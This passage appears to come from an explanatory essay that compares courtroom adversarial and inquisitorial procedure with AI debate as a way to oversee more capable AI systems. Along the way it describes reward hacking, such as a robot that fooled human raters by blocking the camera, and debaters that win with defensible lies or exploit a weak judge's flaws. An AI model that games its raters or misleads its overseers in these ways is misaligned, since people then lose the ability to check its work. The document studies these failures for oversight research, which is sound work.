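# Courtroom adversarial procedure as a model for AI debate and for mandated AI oversight

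## Courts, lay judges and the oversight of more capable AI systems

Judges and jurors regularly decide questions they could not answer alone, such as whether a drug caused an illness or whether a girder cracked because of bad steel or bad drawings. They rely on specialists, who are usually called by someone who wants a particular answer. People who supervise AI systems have begun to face much the same difficulty, because they must judge claims made by systems that know more than they do. A system produces several thousand lines of code, or a long proof, along with an assurance that the work is sound, and the person who must accept or reject it cannot really check it.

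A lay judge is anyone who must decide a question without expertise in it. The term covers jurors, professional judges hearing engineering disputes, and human overseers of AI. Legal systems have worked for centuries on how to help such people decide, and AI researchers have borrowed one of their methods, adversarial argument. In AI debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge picks the winner. Courts provide the longest record of whether this kind of contest helps the judge.

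### Two ways to run a dispute

In adversarial procedure, opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge decides the dispute based on what they present. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another official who belongs to neither side leads the search for evidence. England, the United States and other common-law countries lean towards adversarial procedure, while France, Germany, Italy and much of the rest of the world lean towards inquisitorial. Lawyers use the word "inquisitorial" neutrally, though it sounds sinister in English.

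The biggest practical difference is that a French or German judge starts the trial with a file on the case, while an American judge, by design, knows almost nothing about it. In *The Search for Truth*, a lecture he gave after nine years as a federal trial judge, Marvin Frankel (1975) described the bench as "a peak of Olympian ignorance". Because nobody has investigated the case on the judge's behalf, a judge who interrupts with questions may expose one side's secret without ever learning of the other's, or pursue an idea that the lawyers have already examined and dropped. Frankel at first disliked the image of the judge as umpire, but he came to keep mostly quiet.

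Suppose a footbridge collapses two years after opening, and the town sues the firm that built it. The town blames the firm's welding, while the firm says the town's engineer designed the supports too thin.

Under adversarial procedure, the town's lawyers hire a metallurgist and the firm's lawyers hire a structural engineer. Each side chooses which pieces of the wreck to test, which documents to demand from the other side and which results to present. At trial, each expert answers friendly questions from the lawyer for their own side, then hostile ones from the opposing lawyer, who has spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the expert's report. The judge keeps order and rules on the law, and the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides whom to believe. Suppose the real cause was the ground under the bridge, and both sides had signed off on a survey they should have questioned. Neither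 side has much reason to bring this up, so the court may never hear of it.

Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge reads the file, decides which questions matter and appoints an engineer who answers to the court. She orders the tests and questions the witnesses herself. The lawyers can suggest further witnesses or object to her decisions, but they don't run the inquiry. She can have the engineer examine the ground even if neither side wants it. She can also settle on the welds as the cause in the first week, because the last bridge case was about welds, and never have the ground examined. At the end she decides the case, alone or with colleagues.

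Real systems mix the two. French examining judges, the magistrates who investigate serious crimes, opened about 33,000 cases in 2005, a year with 1.1 million criminal rulings. Police and prosecutors investigated nearly everything else. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, a 1998 defence of American procedure, the legal ethics professor Monroe Freedman cites research on France, Italy and Germany to argue that the judge's file often contains little more than what the police put into it. Some American judges, meanwhile, do more than umpire. Frankel describes how a colleague, Charles Wyzanski, made it plain to a jury that he thought the prosecutors had indicted the wrong people. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a later trial before a different judge ended in a conviction. An adversarial case can also have more than two sides. Freedman gives the example of a car accident in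 which the driver, the mechanic, the carmaker and the brake supplier might each be at fault, and American rules let a court bring all of them in. The town in the bridge case could likewise sue the steel supplier and the surveyor, which would give someone a reason to talk about the ground.

Comparing courts by who gathers the evidence, who questions the witnesses and who decides the case is more useful than classifying countries as adversarial or inquisitorial. A designer of AI oversight can assign these three jobs separately.

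### The claim for partisan contest, and the doubt

The most famous claim for adversarial procedure is that cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the opposing lawyer, is "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar of evidence law, held this view while granting that lawyers often abused cross-examination. The law professor Jules Epstein, who quotes the line, describes the standing of cross-examination among lawyers as "mythic". LSU Law Center's *Cross-Examination* points out that the theory depends on the opposing lawyers understanding technical testimony well enough to recognise the truth when it appears. A lawyer who doesn't understand the metallurgy in a case can make an expert witness seem untrustworthy without being able to reliably find her mistakes.

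Lon Fuller, the American legal philosopher, made a different argument, about how judges think. A judge needs a working theory of the case to know which evidence is relevant, so she labels the case early, based on a familiar pattern. Evidence against that label then gets less than her full attention. Fuller thought a contest between partisans was the only effective remedy for this tendency to "judge too swiftly", because each side keeps the judge from settling on the other's theory. The tendency doesn't require laziness or prejudice, he added, so it can affect a conscientious judge like the inquisitorial judge who fixed on the welds in the first week.

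Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, raised the classic doubt about adversarial trials in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He argued that lawyers profess a "truth" theory of trials but practise a "fight" theory, and that the tricks that win fights, such as rattling an honest witness, hinder the court. He compared them to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes. Frankel, who acknowledged that he was following Frank, complained that American procedure ranks truth too low among the values courts serve. He argued that the advocate's business is to win without breaking the law, and that when two sides flatly contradict each other about a fact, one of them must be wrong.

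These claims are based on experience and intuition, not measurement. Freedman says that most American lawyers and judges share Fuller's view on the strength of intuition and practical experience. Frankel admits in a footnote that his general statements about trials rest on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges. Their long experience in and around courts deserves weight, but the lawyers among them saw the process from inside, and a trial's outcome can rarely be checked against a known right answer.

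Fuller and Frankel disagree less than it seems. Fuller worried about how judges think about evidence once they have it. Frankel worried about which evidence reaches them, since courts wait passively for what the parties choose to present and often don't suspect what has been left out. Both could be right, because a contest between parties could keep a judge's mind open and still deprive the judge of evidence.

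Fuller thought some questions were unsuitable for a court however good the advocates were. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) calls a problem "polycentric" when each part of the answer changes what the other parts should be, as a pull on one strand of a spider's web shifts the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a person sues a railway after an accident at a crossing, and the court finds that the railway was negligent not to build an underpass. But the other crossings on the line may be no different, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, through blasting accidents for instance, than the underpasses would save. The two parties can't put that problem before the judge, because neither of them is arguing about the whole line. Fuller saw polycentricity as a matter of degree, with some of it hidden in nearly every case. Overseers of AI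 will face some questions that two sides can argue about, such as whether particular welds failed, and others that mostly don't suit that format, such as how a county should spend its bridge budget.

### Training AI systems on human judgments

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many of these judgments to build a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers that score well. The method's main attraction is that people only have to recognise a good answer, without writing down what makes it good.

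Training an AI system on human ratings rewards whatever the raters mark as better. If they cannot tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, both earn the same reward, and if the wrong proof is easier to produce, training will push the system towards it. OpenAI described a small, clear case in 2017. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Learning to score well by exploiting errors in the judge or reward signal, instead of doing the task, is called reward hacking. It doesn't require any intention to deceive, and collecting more judgments does not fix it if all the evaluators see the same camera view.

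A second camera would have solved the problem with the robot. The equivalent is much less obvious for a long piece of software or an argument in a field the evaluator has never studied. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. The supervisor might split a task into pieces small enough to check, or use another AI system to look for errors. AI debate is one of these methods. It relies on an opponent with an interest in finding the flaw to find it and show it to the judge.

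Fuller notes that a livestock judge at an agricultural fair is impartial and makes decisions, yet is not doing what a court does, because nothing in her office entitles anyone to present proofs and arguments to her. A person who marks the better of two chatbot answers is in the same position, since she decides just by looking at the answers. AI debate would give her something closer to a hearing, in which it is a debater's job to point out what is wrong with an answer.

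One weakness of the comparison with courts is that a trial judge mostly lacks knowledge of the facts, while an AI overseer may also lack the ability to follow the evidence. Lawyers assume that judges and juries can follow evidence once someone explains it, an assumption that jury research has tested. When they can't, other experts could still check it, as engineers could check a metallurgist's report. With AI, the gap in ability can widen with each new system, until no human expert can check the evidence.

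### Accuracy, acceptance and protection

People often praise adversarial procedure for different reasons. One is accuracy, meaning that the judge more often reaches the true answer. Another is acceptance, meaning that the parties, including the loser, feel they have had a fair hearing. A third is protection against state power, meaning that a government cannot easily ruin someone it dislikes. Freedman claims all three benefits for the American system and explicitly distinguishes them.

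Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that in experiments by the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their co-workers, participants who could choose a procedure invariably preferred adversarial ones, whatever the system in their own country. This preference does not by itself show how often adversarial hearings reach the right answer, since a party can be satisfied with a court that made a mistake.

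Protecting defendants can make verdicts less accurate. American criminal courts sometimes exclude reliable evidence, and they demand proof beyond reasonable doubt knowing that many guilty people will go free as a result. Frankel mentions an able defence lawyer who liked to remind juries that they were deciding only whether the prosecution had proved guilt, not whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. That is correct as doctrine, but it would be an odd thing to tell someone whose only aim was to find out what happened.

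By protecting their clients, defence lawyers sometimes also improve the evidence in later prosecutions. Freedman retells a case from one community where defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions rested on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police started to use hidden transmitters and marked money. Some of the lawyers' clients were presumably guilty, but the police gathered better evidence in later cases because they expected the defence to challenge it.

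AI oversight mainly needs to be accurate. Someone deciding whether to run a piece of code wants to know whether it is safe, and a procedure that leaves everyone feeling heard but passes bad code has failed. Acceptance of the outcome and protection of the parties' rights also matter when a government wants to impose a review on a company, because the company is then a party with rights of its own. Much of the courtroom's good reputation rests on acceptance and protection, so a lawyer could defend adversarial trials wholeheartedly on those grounds while thinking them mediocre at finding the truth.

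AI researchers are better placed than lawyers to find out whether adversarial argument leads judges to the truth. Some critics object that scientists do not settle questions by trial. Freedman replies that a cure either works or it doesn't, whereas in most litigation nobody can be certain that the verdict matches the truth. Many questions about AI systems have answers that can be checked, as a cure can. An experimenter can choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, let the two sides argue and count how often the judge is right.

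## What the debate proposal took from the courtroom

AI debate closely resembles a trial in having two opponents, a judge who knows less than either of them, and a verdict. But most of the design comes from computer science, and its designers deliberately left out some things that lawyers take for granted.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out a game for two AI systems and a human judge. It has five steps:

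1. Both systems see the same question.
2. Each system states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, which makes the game "zero-sum", and each system tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from plain-language instructions, for instance to pick whichever system said the most useful true thing.

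In the paper's running example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first system, says Alaska. Bob, the second, says Bali, which is warmer, and the person likes the idea. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. The person has changed their mind twice by then, and might have felt sure at each stage, so the debate should continue until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

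Developers would train a system through self-play, having it play this game repeatedly against a copy of itself and adjusting it towards whatever wins. People couldn't judge that many debates, so a reward model trained on their verdicts would judge most of them.

After training, a user could accept the system's opening answer without holding a debate, because that answer should already be one the system predicts will survive an attack. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described more careful options, such as simulating a thousand debates on the question or having the user judge a few of them personally. The threat of a challenge also improved the police work in Freedman's drug cases. AI debate relies on this effect far more than courts do, because its main purpose is to shape a system's answers before anyone objects to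 them.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This can hold even if a lie sounds better than the truth at first, but the opponent has to be able to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it once the opponent points it out. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that two perfect players would both tell the truth as convincingly as they could, that ordinary training methods could get close to such play, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

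### How a short exchange can settle a long question

The full case for an answer is usually enormous, branching like a tree into every point, every reply to each point, and every reply to those replies. A debate follows just one path through the tree. The hope is that if strong opponents choose the path, each aiming for the other's weakest spot, the judge can infer from the result which side would win if the whole tree were examined. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals finish a game, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

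Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, makes the idea precise. Suppose a simple program, H, replaces the human judge. H reads what the debaters give it and answers yes or no. It must be fast enough to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

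On its own, H can answer only the questions it can work out. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, H can deal with harder questions, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing one. An opponent who replies to the solution extends the range further by pointing out flaws that H would have missed. Most computer scientists believe that each further turn extends the range again, though nobody has proved that these classes of problem differ. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

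In symbols, q is the question, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and each turn adds one of these two quantifiers:

| What H hears | The answer is yes if | Class of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One statement, x | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| n alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP |
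| Polynomially many statements | The same formula, with n growing with the length of q | PSPACE |

The third row means that Alice has some statement x for which H says yes whatever Bob replies. Alice needs only one such statement, but it has to survive every possible reply, so her turns get "there is" and Bob's get "for every". The PSPACE result follows from a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of these alternating quantifiers, because a debate can go through the chain one quantifier per turn.

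Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Say the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She then has to say how many of her seven are below 8 and how many are between 8 and 15. She says four and three. The four is correct, so Bob challenges the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and Alice says there is one in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice now has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge rules for Bob because 15 is divisible by 3.

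Alice could have hidden her extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total at each stage, so a false total always leaves at least one false half. If she had started with the right answer, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge only added small numbers and checked whether one number was prime. The method also needs few rounds. Four halvings were enough for 16 numbers, and it would take about 30 for a billion and around a thousand for all the numbers of up to 300 digits, which no computer could ever check one by one.

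Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, and for 300-digit numbers nobody has any way to find out. If Bob knew only that Alice's total was wrong, he couldn't point to the mistake, a difficulty that researchers later called the obfuscated argument. The theorem avoids it by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, and it also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies only, but the results do show that a judge's limited ability doesn't have to limit which questions a debate can settle.

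Irving and colleagues imagine a human judging a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small logical step, which the judge might be able to check without knowing what all the words mean. Since Alice has committed herself to where the *first* mistake is, she can't just object to one line after another. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and with good reason, since people may be bad at checking logic that contains words they don't understand. Many questions also don't divide up as neatly as a count or a proof. The cause of a bridge collapse might depend on how several weak pieces of evidence fit together, and Irving and colleagues admit that they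 don't know whether examining a single piece gives the right result in such cases.

### The test with handwritten digits

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a serious argument in English, so the researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge saw only the pixels that the players revealed, one at a time, up to a total of four or six.

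The judge was a small neural network classifier that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen pixels. Instead of training the players, they used a search program that picked each player's moves by trying thousands of possible continuations on the judge.

With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy without debate was 48.2%, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

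These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the tasks differ. On random pixels the judge had to choose among all ten digits, while in the debate it only had to compare the two digits that the players had named. The scoring partly offset this difference, since the liar won if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. In another version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong digits. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is the fairer comparison with random pixels, and honesty still has an advantage, though a much smaller one. The gap between the two versions also shows how much it helps to make the liar commit to one digit.

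The pixels were what this reference calls verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but can't fake because the judge can check it once it is shown. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. The liar's successes clustered on 8s and 9s, and the researchers suspected that this rule was the reason.

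Irving and colleagues also built a website where three people could play a similar game about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won in informal games, but that may have had more to do with human weaknesses than with debate. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a judge can ruin the game by asking both players to list as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. A liar struggles to keep up, but an AI system might not.

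### How far the courtroom inspired it

Irving described how the idea arose in the Future of Life Institute interview. He had been talking to Christiano about amplification, Christiano's scheme in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and the person combines the answers. Irving worried that this would be inefficient. He had also been thinking about training one AI system to explain another's answers, then a third to explain the explanations, but couldn't see where that would end.

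AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, changed his mind. Its strength came partly from searching through possible lines of play. If the second system's job was to find flaws in the first one's answer, and the third one's job was to find flaws in those criticisms, the explanations became a zero-sum game, which machine learning was already good at. This account doesn't mention courts. The 2018 paper also says that the researchers found debate while trying to understand amplification better. It cites no legal scholarship, and its source on how competitive debaters score points is an episode of the radio show *Radiolab*.

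In their paper, Irving and colleagues list how AI debate differs from contests between people, then call existing human debates "a useful analogy". They single out legal argument because it has experts explaining details to judges and juries who have no knowledge of the field. They add that knowing more about when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it fails to, would help in designing AI debates. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

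The comparison with expert witnesses overlooks the fact that an AI debater acts as both witness and lawyer and is rewarded only for winning. In the bridge case from the previous section, those roles belong to different people. The town's lawyer is there to win, while the metallurgist is supposed to answer truthfully, even if the town is paying her.

Irving and Askell's paper is about what AI safety researchers should learn from people who study human judgement, but it adds very little to the legal analogy. They list law among the fields next to social science that might be useful, use medical malpractice as an example of a question that takes specialist knowledge, and suggest that lawyers could act as expert debaters in experiments. Their most interesting remark is that most experts may only have practice in trying to tell the truth, with the possible exception of experts in law, politics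 or philosophy, who may know how to build a consistent but misleading story. That would make lawyers useful in an experiment that needs skilled liars. Jerome Frank made much the same point about lawyers, but as a criticism of trials.

The courtroom was an analogy that the researchers noticed, and the formal model would look the same without it. Evidence about how well trials reach the truth would therefore neither refute the PSPACE result nor prove the central claim. Courts are useful evidence about what the formal model leaves out, such as judges who get confused and advocates who miss the winning point.

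### Where AI debate departs from a trial

The lawyer for the building firm has to argue that the firm's welds were sound, whatever she believes. Debaters in the 2018 game choose what to argue for, and both can choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues saw this as a safety feature because neither debater is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge. If honesty is the winning strategy, debates between strong systems should often end in agreement, since a debater that disputed a true statement would lose. But debaters are still rewarded for winning, so one that finds a falsehood it can defend successfully is free to choose it.

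A party at a trial can lose one argument and still win the case. If the town's lawyers discredit one of the firm's three experts, the other two may be enough. In AI debate, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Without this rule, a debater could make forty points and claim victory because its opponent had time to answer only thirty, and a short debate could no longer substitute for examining the whole tree of arguments.

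The rule works badly for cases that depend on lots of weak evidence. Suppose the case against the welds consists of some rust, a witness who heard a crack and a similar failure in another town. None of these proves much alone, and an opponent could attack any of them. The proposed remedy is for debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Irving and colleagues were not sure this would work. They also thought judges might find the rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally powerful point after the opponent had shown a less impressive one to be misleading.

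The judge can also punish a debater for misleading statements that its opponent exposes, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. This makes sense in training, where there will be many more debates and the aim is to discourage the habit of misleading. A court that catches a witness lying usually still has to decide the case.

Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it works. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though a debater might still have trouble proving to the judge that the other had lied. The proposal has no real counterpart in court, where it would be a bit like letting each side's lawyers sit in on the other side's private meetings.

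Later experiments moved back towards the courtroom. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned each debater a side, because measuring how often judges could tell a right answer from a wrong one requires somebody to argue for the wrong one. They also dropped the idea that a judge should automatically vote against a debater who has told a lie, because their debaters were people who sometimes misread the source text, and a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. Their judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie anyway.

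Michael and colleagues also let the judge question the debaters between turns. Irving and Askell had learned from an informal debate at OpenAI why this might matter. The layperson judging that debate misunderstood the question and asked nothing, so the honest debater never realised, and the layperson picked the liar. Frankel worried about the opposite problem, that a judge who asks questions might blunder into a case the lawyers understand better.

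These changes affect how to read the experimental results. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, where a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. The study tested assigned advocates and a judge who asks questions, so its result applies only indirectly to the 2018 game, where a debater may concede the truth at the start.

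### The critics of litigation, and the honest investigator

Michael and colleagues also compare AI debate with litigation much more directly than the 2018 paper does. They collect objections to adversarial trials from Frank, Frankel and Keith Findley, an American law professor. The more skilful advocate can win with the worse case. American prosecutors have more money than the defence, and better access to police, forensic laboratories and the crime scene. Advocates withhold evidence to ambush each other. Trials take so long and cost so much that defendants often accept a plea bargain, sometimes against their own interests. Lawyers also distort the facts, for instance in how they handle witnesses.

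Some of these problems look easier to fix with AI. If the same model argues both sides, neither side has the better advocate, and a debate that would take weeks in a courtroom costs little to run on a computer. This is a good answer to the complaints about money and skill, but copies of one model also share blind spots. If the model tends to leave out ground surveys, neither copy's argument will cover the ground under the bridge. On the deeper objection, Michael and colleagues say it is an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth.

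These objections might lead some to prefer an inquisitorial design, in which a neutral AI system investigates the question and reports what it finds. Michael and colleagues reply that such a system would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, which nobody knows how to provide. The inquisitorial design therefore assumes a solution to the problem that debate is meant to solve.

The reply is strong for training, because a developer who already had an AI investigator that reliably reported the truth could ask it the question directly. But the reply only rules out relying on a single trusted AI system. A human official could still lead the inquiry and use several AI systems that she doesn't fully trust, just as the judge in the bridge case could appoint a second engineer to check the first one's work.

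AI debate also needs a neutral party, because the model that stands in for human judges during training has to predict their verdicts faithfully. Irving and colleagues assume that judging is easier than debating, which would let this model be weaker than the debaters. In the podcast, Irving said that if the judge model needed human-level ability, developers would have to align it before they could use debate to align anything else. He called that concern unresolved.

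### Five premises

A supporter of debate who argues from courts to AI oversight has to defend five premises. The work of Irving and his co-authors already contains the first four, more or less openly.

1. *Opposed interests bring out the evidence.* Each side looks for whatever hurts the other and shows it to the judge. This gives the judge nothing when neither side gains from a fact, as with the faulty survey that both the town and the firm had approved.

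2. *The sides are matched closely enough that truth decides.* Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Being equal isn't sufficient either. In the podcast Irving imagines a debate about whether any black swans exist, when there is exactly one in the world. The honest debater wins by pointing to it, but only if that debater is good enough to find it.

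3. *A lay judge can tell the better case.* The judge has to follow the argument and give up a mistaken belief when a debater shows that it is mistaken. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, and suggest training judges, selecting the better ones or having several vote.

4. *Rules keep the contest checkable.* At some point the judge has to be able to look at something that the debaters can't fake, such as a pixel or a passage from a document. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that only the debaters have seen. If the coin stays hidden, two debaters can argue about heads and tails for ever, and the judge will learn nothing.

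5. *An institution can supply such a contest for real systems.* The 2018 proposal hardly needs this premise, because the developer runs both debaters, sets the reward and picks the judge. A government that wanted adversarial review of a company's AI system would have to find an opponent, pay for its work, get it access to the system and give the decision to someone independent of the company.

Some of these premises matter more than others. Without a suitable institution, a sound method would go unused outside the companies that chose to adopt it. A judge who isn't good enough is a bigger problem. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Debaters would win by helping those judges see past their mistakes and prejudices, but would exploit the same flaws in weaker judges. Irving and Askell offer this only as an intuition, and they don't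 know which side of the threshold people are on. If they are right, more capable debaters would make a weak judge's decisions worse.

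## Whether opposed interests bring out the evidence

Suppose a judge has to choose between two claims, A and B, and that of ten relevant documents, seven support A and three support B. The judge can check that any document she sees is genuine, but she knows nothing else about the dispute, so she counts the documents on each side. If only B's advocate turns up, he shows the three documents that help him and the judge finds for B, even though everything he showed was true. If A's advocate also turns up with copies of the same ten documents, he shows the other seven, and the judge finds for A simply by counting, even if neither advocate cares about the truth.

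Now suppose that five of A's seven documents exist only in B's files. A's advocate can show two, B's advocate shows three, and the judge finds for B. Both sides argued and nobody forged anything, but the result is the same as if only B's advocate had appeared. A's advocate has a reason to show the other five documents but no access to them. Courts respond by ordering each side to hand over documents it would rather keep. The same problem will arise with AI developers, who hold most of the evidence about their own systems.

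The hidden coin toss in the 2018 debate paper is an extreme case in which opposed interests bring out no evidence. The judge would hear the same two speeches whichever way the coin fell, so she would be right half the time, however long the debate went on. Irving and colleagues therefore require that the material debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". They want debaters to quote from things far too big for a judge to examine in full, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. The judge would see only what the debaters select, and the hope is that two opposed selections are enough for her to decide correctly.

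### What a judge can read into silence

A sharper judge would not have needed A's advocate. If she knew that there were ten documents, that B's advocate had all of them and that he would show any that helped him, she could work out that the seven he held back favoured A.

Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1980s, usually assuming that evidence is verifiable, as the pixels are in the MNIST test. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge understands the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject. If the judge lacks that understanding or knowledge, competition is not generally sufficient. Competition helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because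 the judge then needs less prior knowledge and less cunning. In other settings, the judge needs both competing parties and a good deal of scepticism.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica say the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. The case of the ten documents meets this condition if both advocates have copies. The case of the collapsed footbridge does not, because the town and the firm would both prefer that nobody looked at the ground. The parties' interests must be opposed on each fact that matters, and they may not be even in a dispute that lasts for years.

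The original form of AI debate has an advantage here because debaters choose their own answers, so one of them can blame the ground and try to win with that answer. A debater assigned to blame the welds is in much the same position as the town's lawyer.

Judges must also decide cases in which nobody produces conclusive evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who listens to two opposed parties. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even assuming that the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

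A simplified bridge case shows how this can happen. The welds are equally likely to be good or bad, and one set of inspection records would show which. The firm did the welding, so it has the records with 90% probability, while the town has them with 30% probability. Each side shows the records only if they help its case.

- If the welds are good, nobody produces the records only when the firm doesn't have them, which is 10% of the time.
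- If the welds are bad, nobody produces them when the town doesn't have them, which is 70% of the time.

When neither party produces the records, the welds are therefore seven times as likely to be bad as good. A judge who always rules against the firm in that situation will be wrong in 5% of all cases. An investigating judge with a 60% chance of finding the records, the average of the two parties' chances, finds nothing in 40% of cases, whether the welds are good or bad. He then has to guess, so he is wrong in 20% of all cases.

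Ruling against the firm when nobody produces the records amounts to giving it the burden of proof, and Shin attributes the advantage of adversarial procedure to this ability to place the burden well. In an earlier version of the article, Shin (1996) attributed the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in one party's information is worth more than the last. In the bridge example, if each side had a 60% chance of holding the records, the judge could infer nothing from silence and the error rate would return to 20%. Surprisingly, lopsided information helps the judge, but only if the judge knows which side is likely to have the records and is willing to hold that side's silence against it.

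*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested Shin's prediction in laboratory proceedings that had failed to reveal the decisive facts. The decision-makers did not draw the inference he had described. Those in the adversarial version were also more inclined to split the money equally than those in the inquisitorial version. An equal split would benefit the building firm if it were hiding damaging records, because it would pay only half of what it owed.

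### Who searches harder

In these models the parties already have evidence and decide whether to show it. But someone has to find it first, which takes time and money. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two partisans to search instead of one neutral investigator. In the paper's model, the organisation can't observe how hard anyone works and can only tie pay to the resulting decision.

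Suppose the town council hires a neutral investigator to look for evidence against the welds and evidence against the design. Each search has a 25% chance of finding something. If only one search succeeds, the council blames that cause. If both or neither succeed, it blames neither. The council can't reward her for that second outcome, because she could produce it without searching, so it pays her a bonus when it blames one of the causes.

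If she investigates only the welds, she earns the bonus 25% of the time. Investigating the design as well raises this to only 37.5%, because the two discoveries sometimes cancel out. When each search has a 50% chance of success, the second search doesn't change her chance of a bonus, and at 60% it lowers that chance from 60% to 48%. Once she has found a problem with the welds, she has no incentive to look further, because a second discovery could cancel the first.

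Two advocates don't face this problem if one earns a bonus when the council blames the welds and the other earns one when it blames the design. Each must search to have any chance of being paid, and neither has to look for the other side's evidence. If *p* is the chance that a search succeeds, *c* is its cost and *w* is the bonus, the neutral investigator does both searches only if *wp*(1 − 2*p*) is at least *c*. An advocate searches if *wp*(1 − *p*) is at least *c*, so a smaller bonus is enough. Once *p* reaches one half, the neutral investigator won't do both searches for any bonus of this kind.

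The argument loses its force if the council can judge the evidence itself, because it could then pay for every sound finding, whichever cause it pointed to. Developers can't do this when they train an AI system to answer questions they can't check. The model therefore gives some support to Michael and colleagues' reply to inquisitorial designs, that nobody knows how to reward a neutral AI investigator directly for finding the truth.

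In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) sold law students facts about a case to test whether partisans search harder for evidence. In the case, a man named Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

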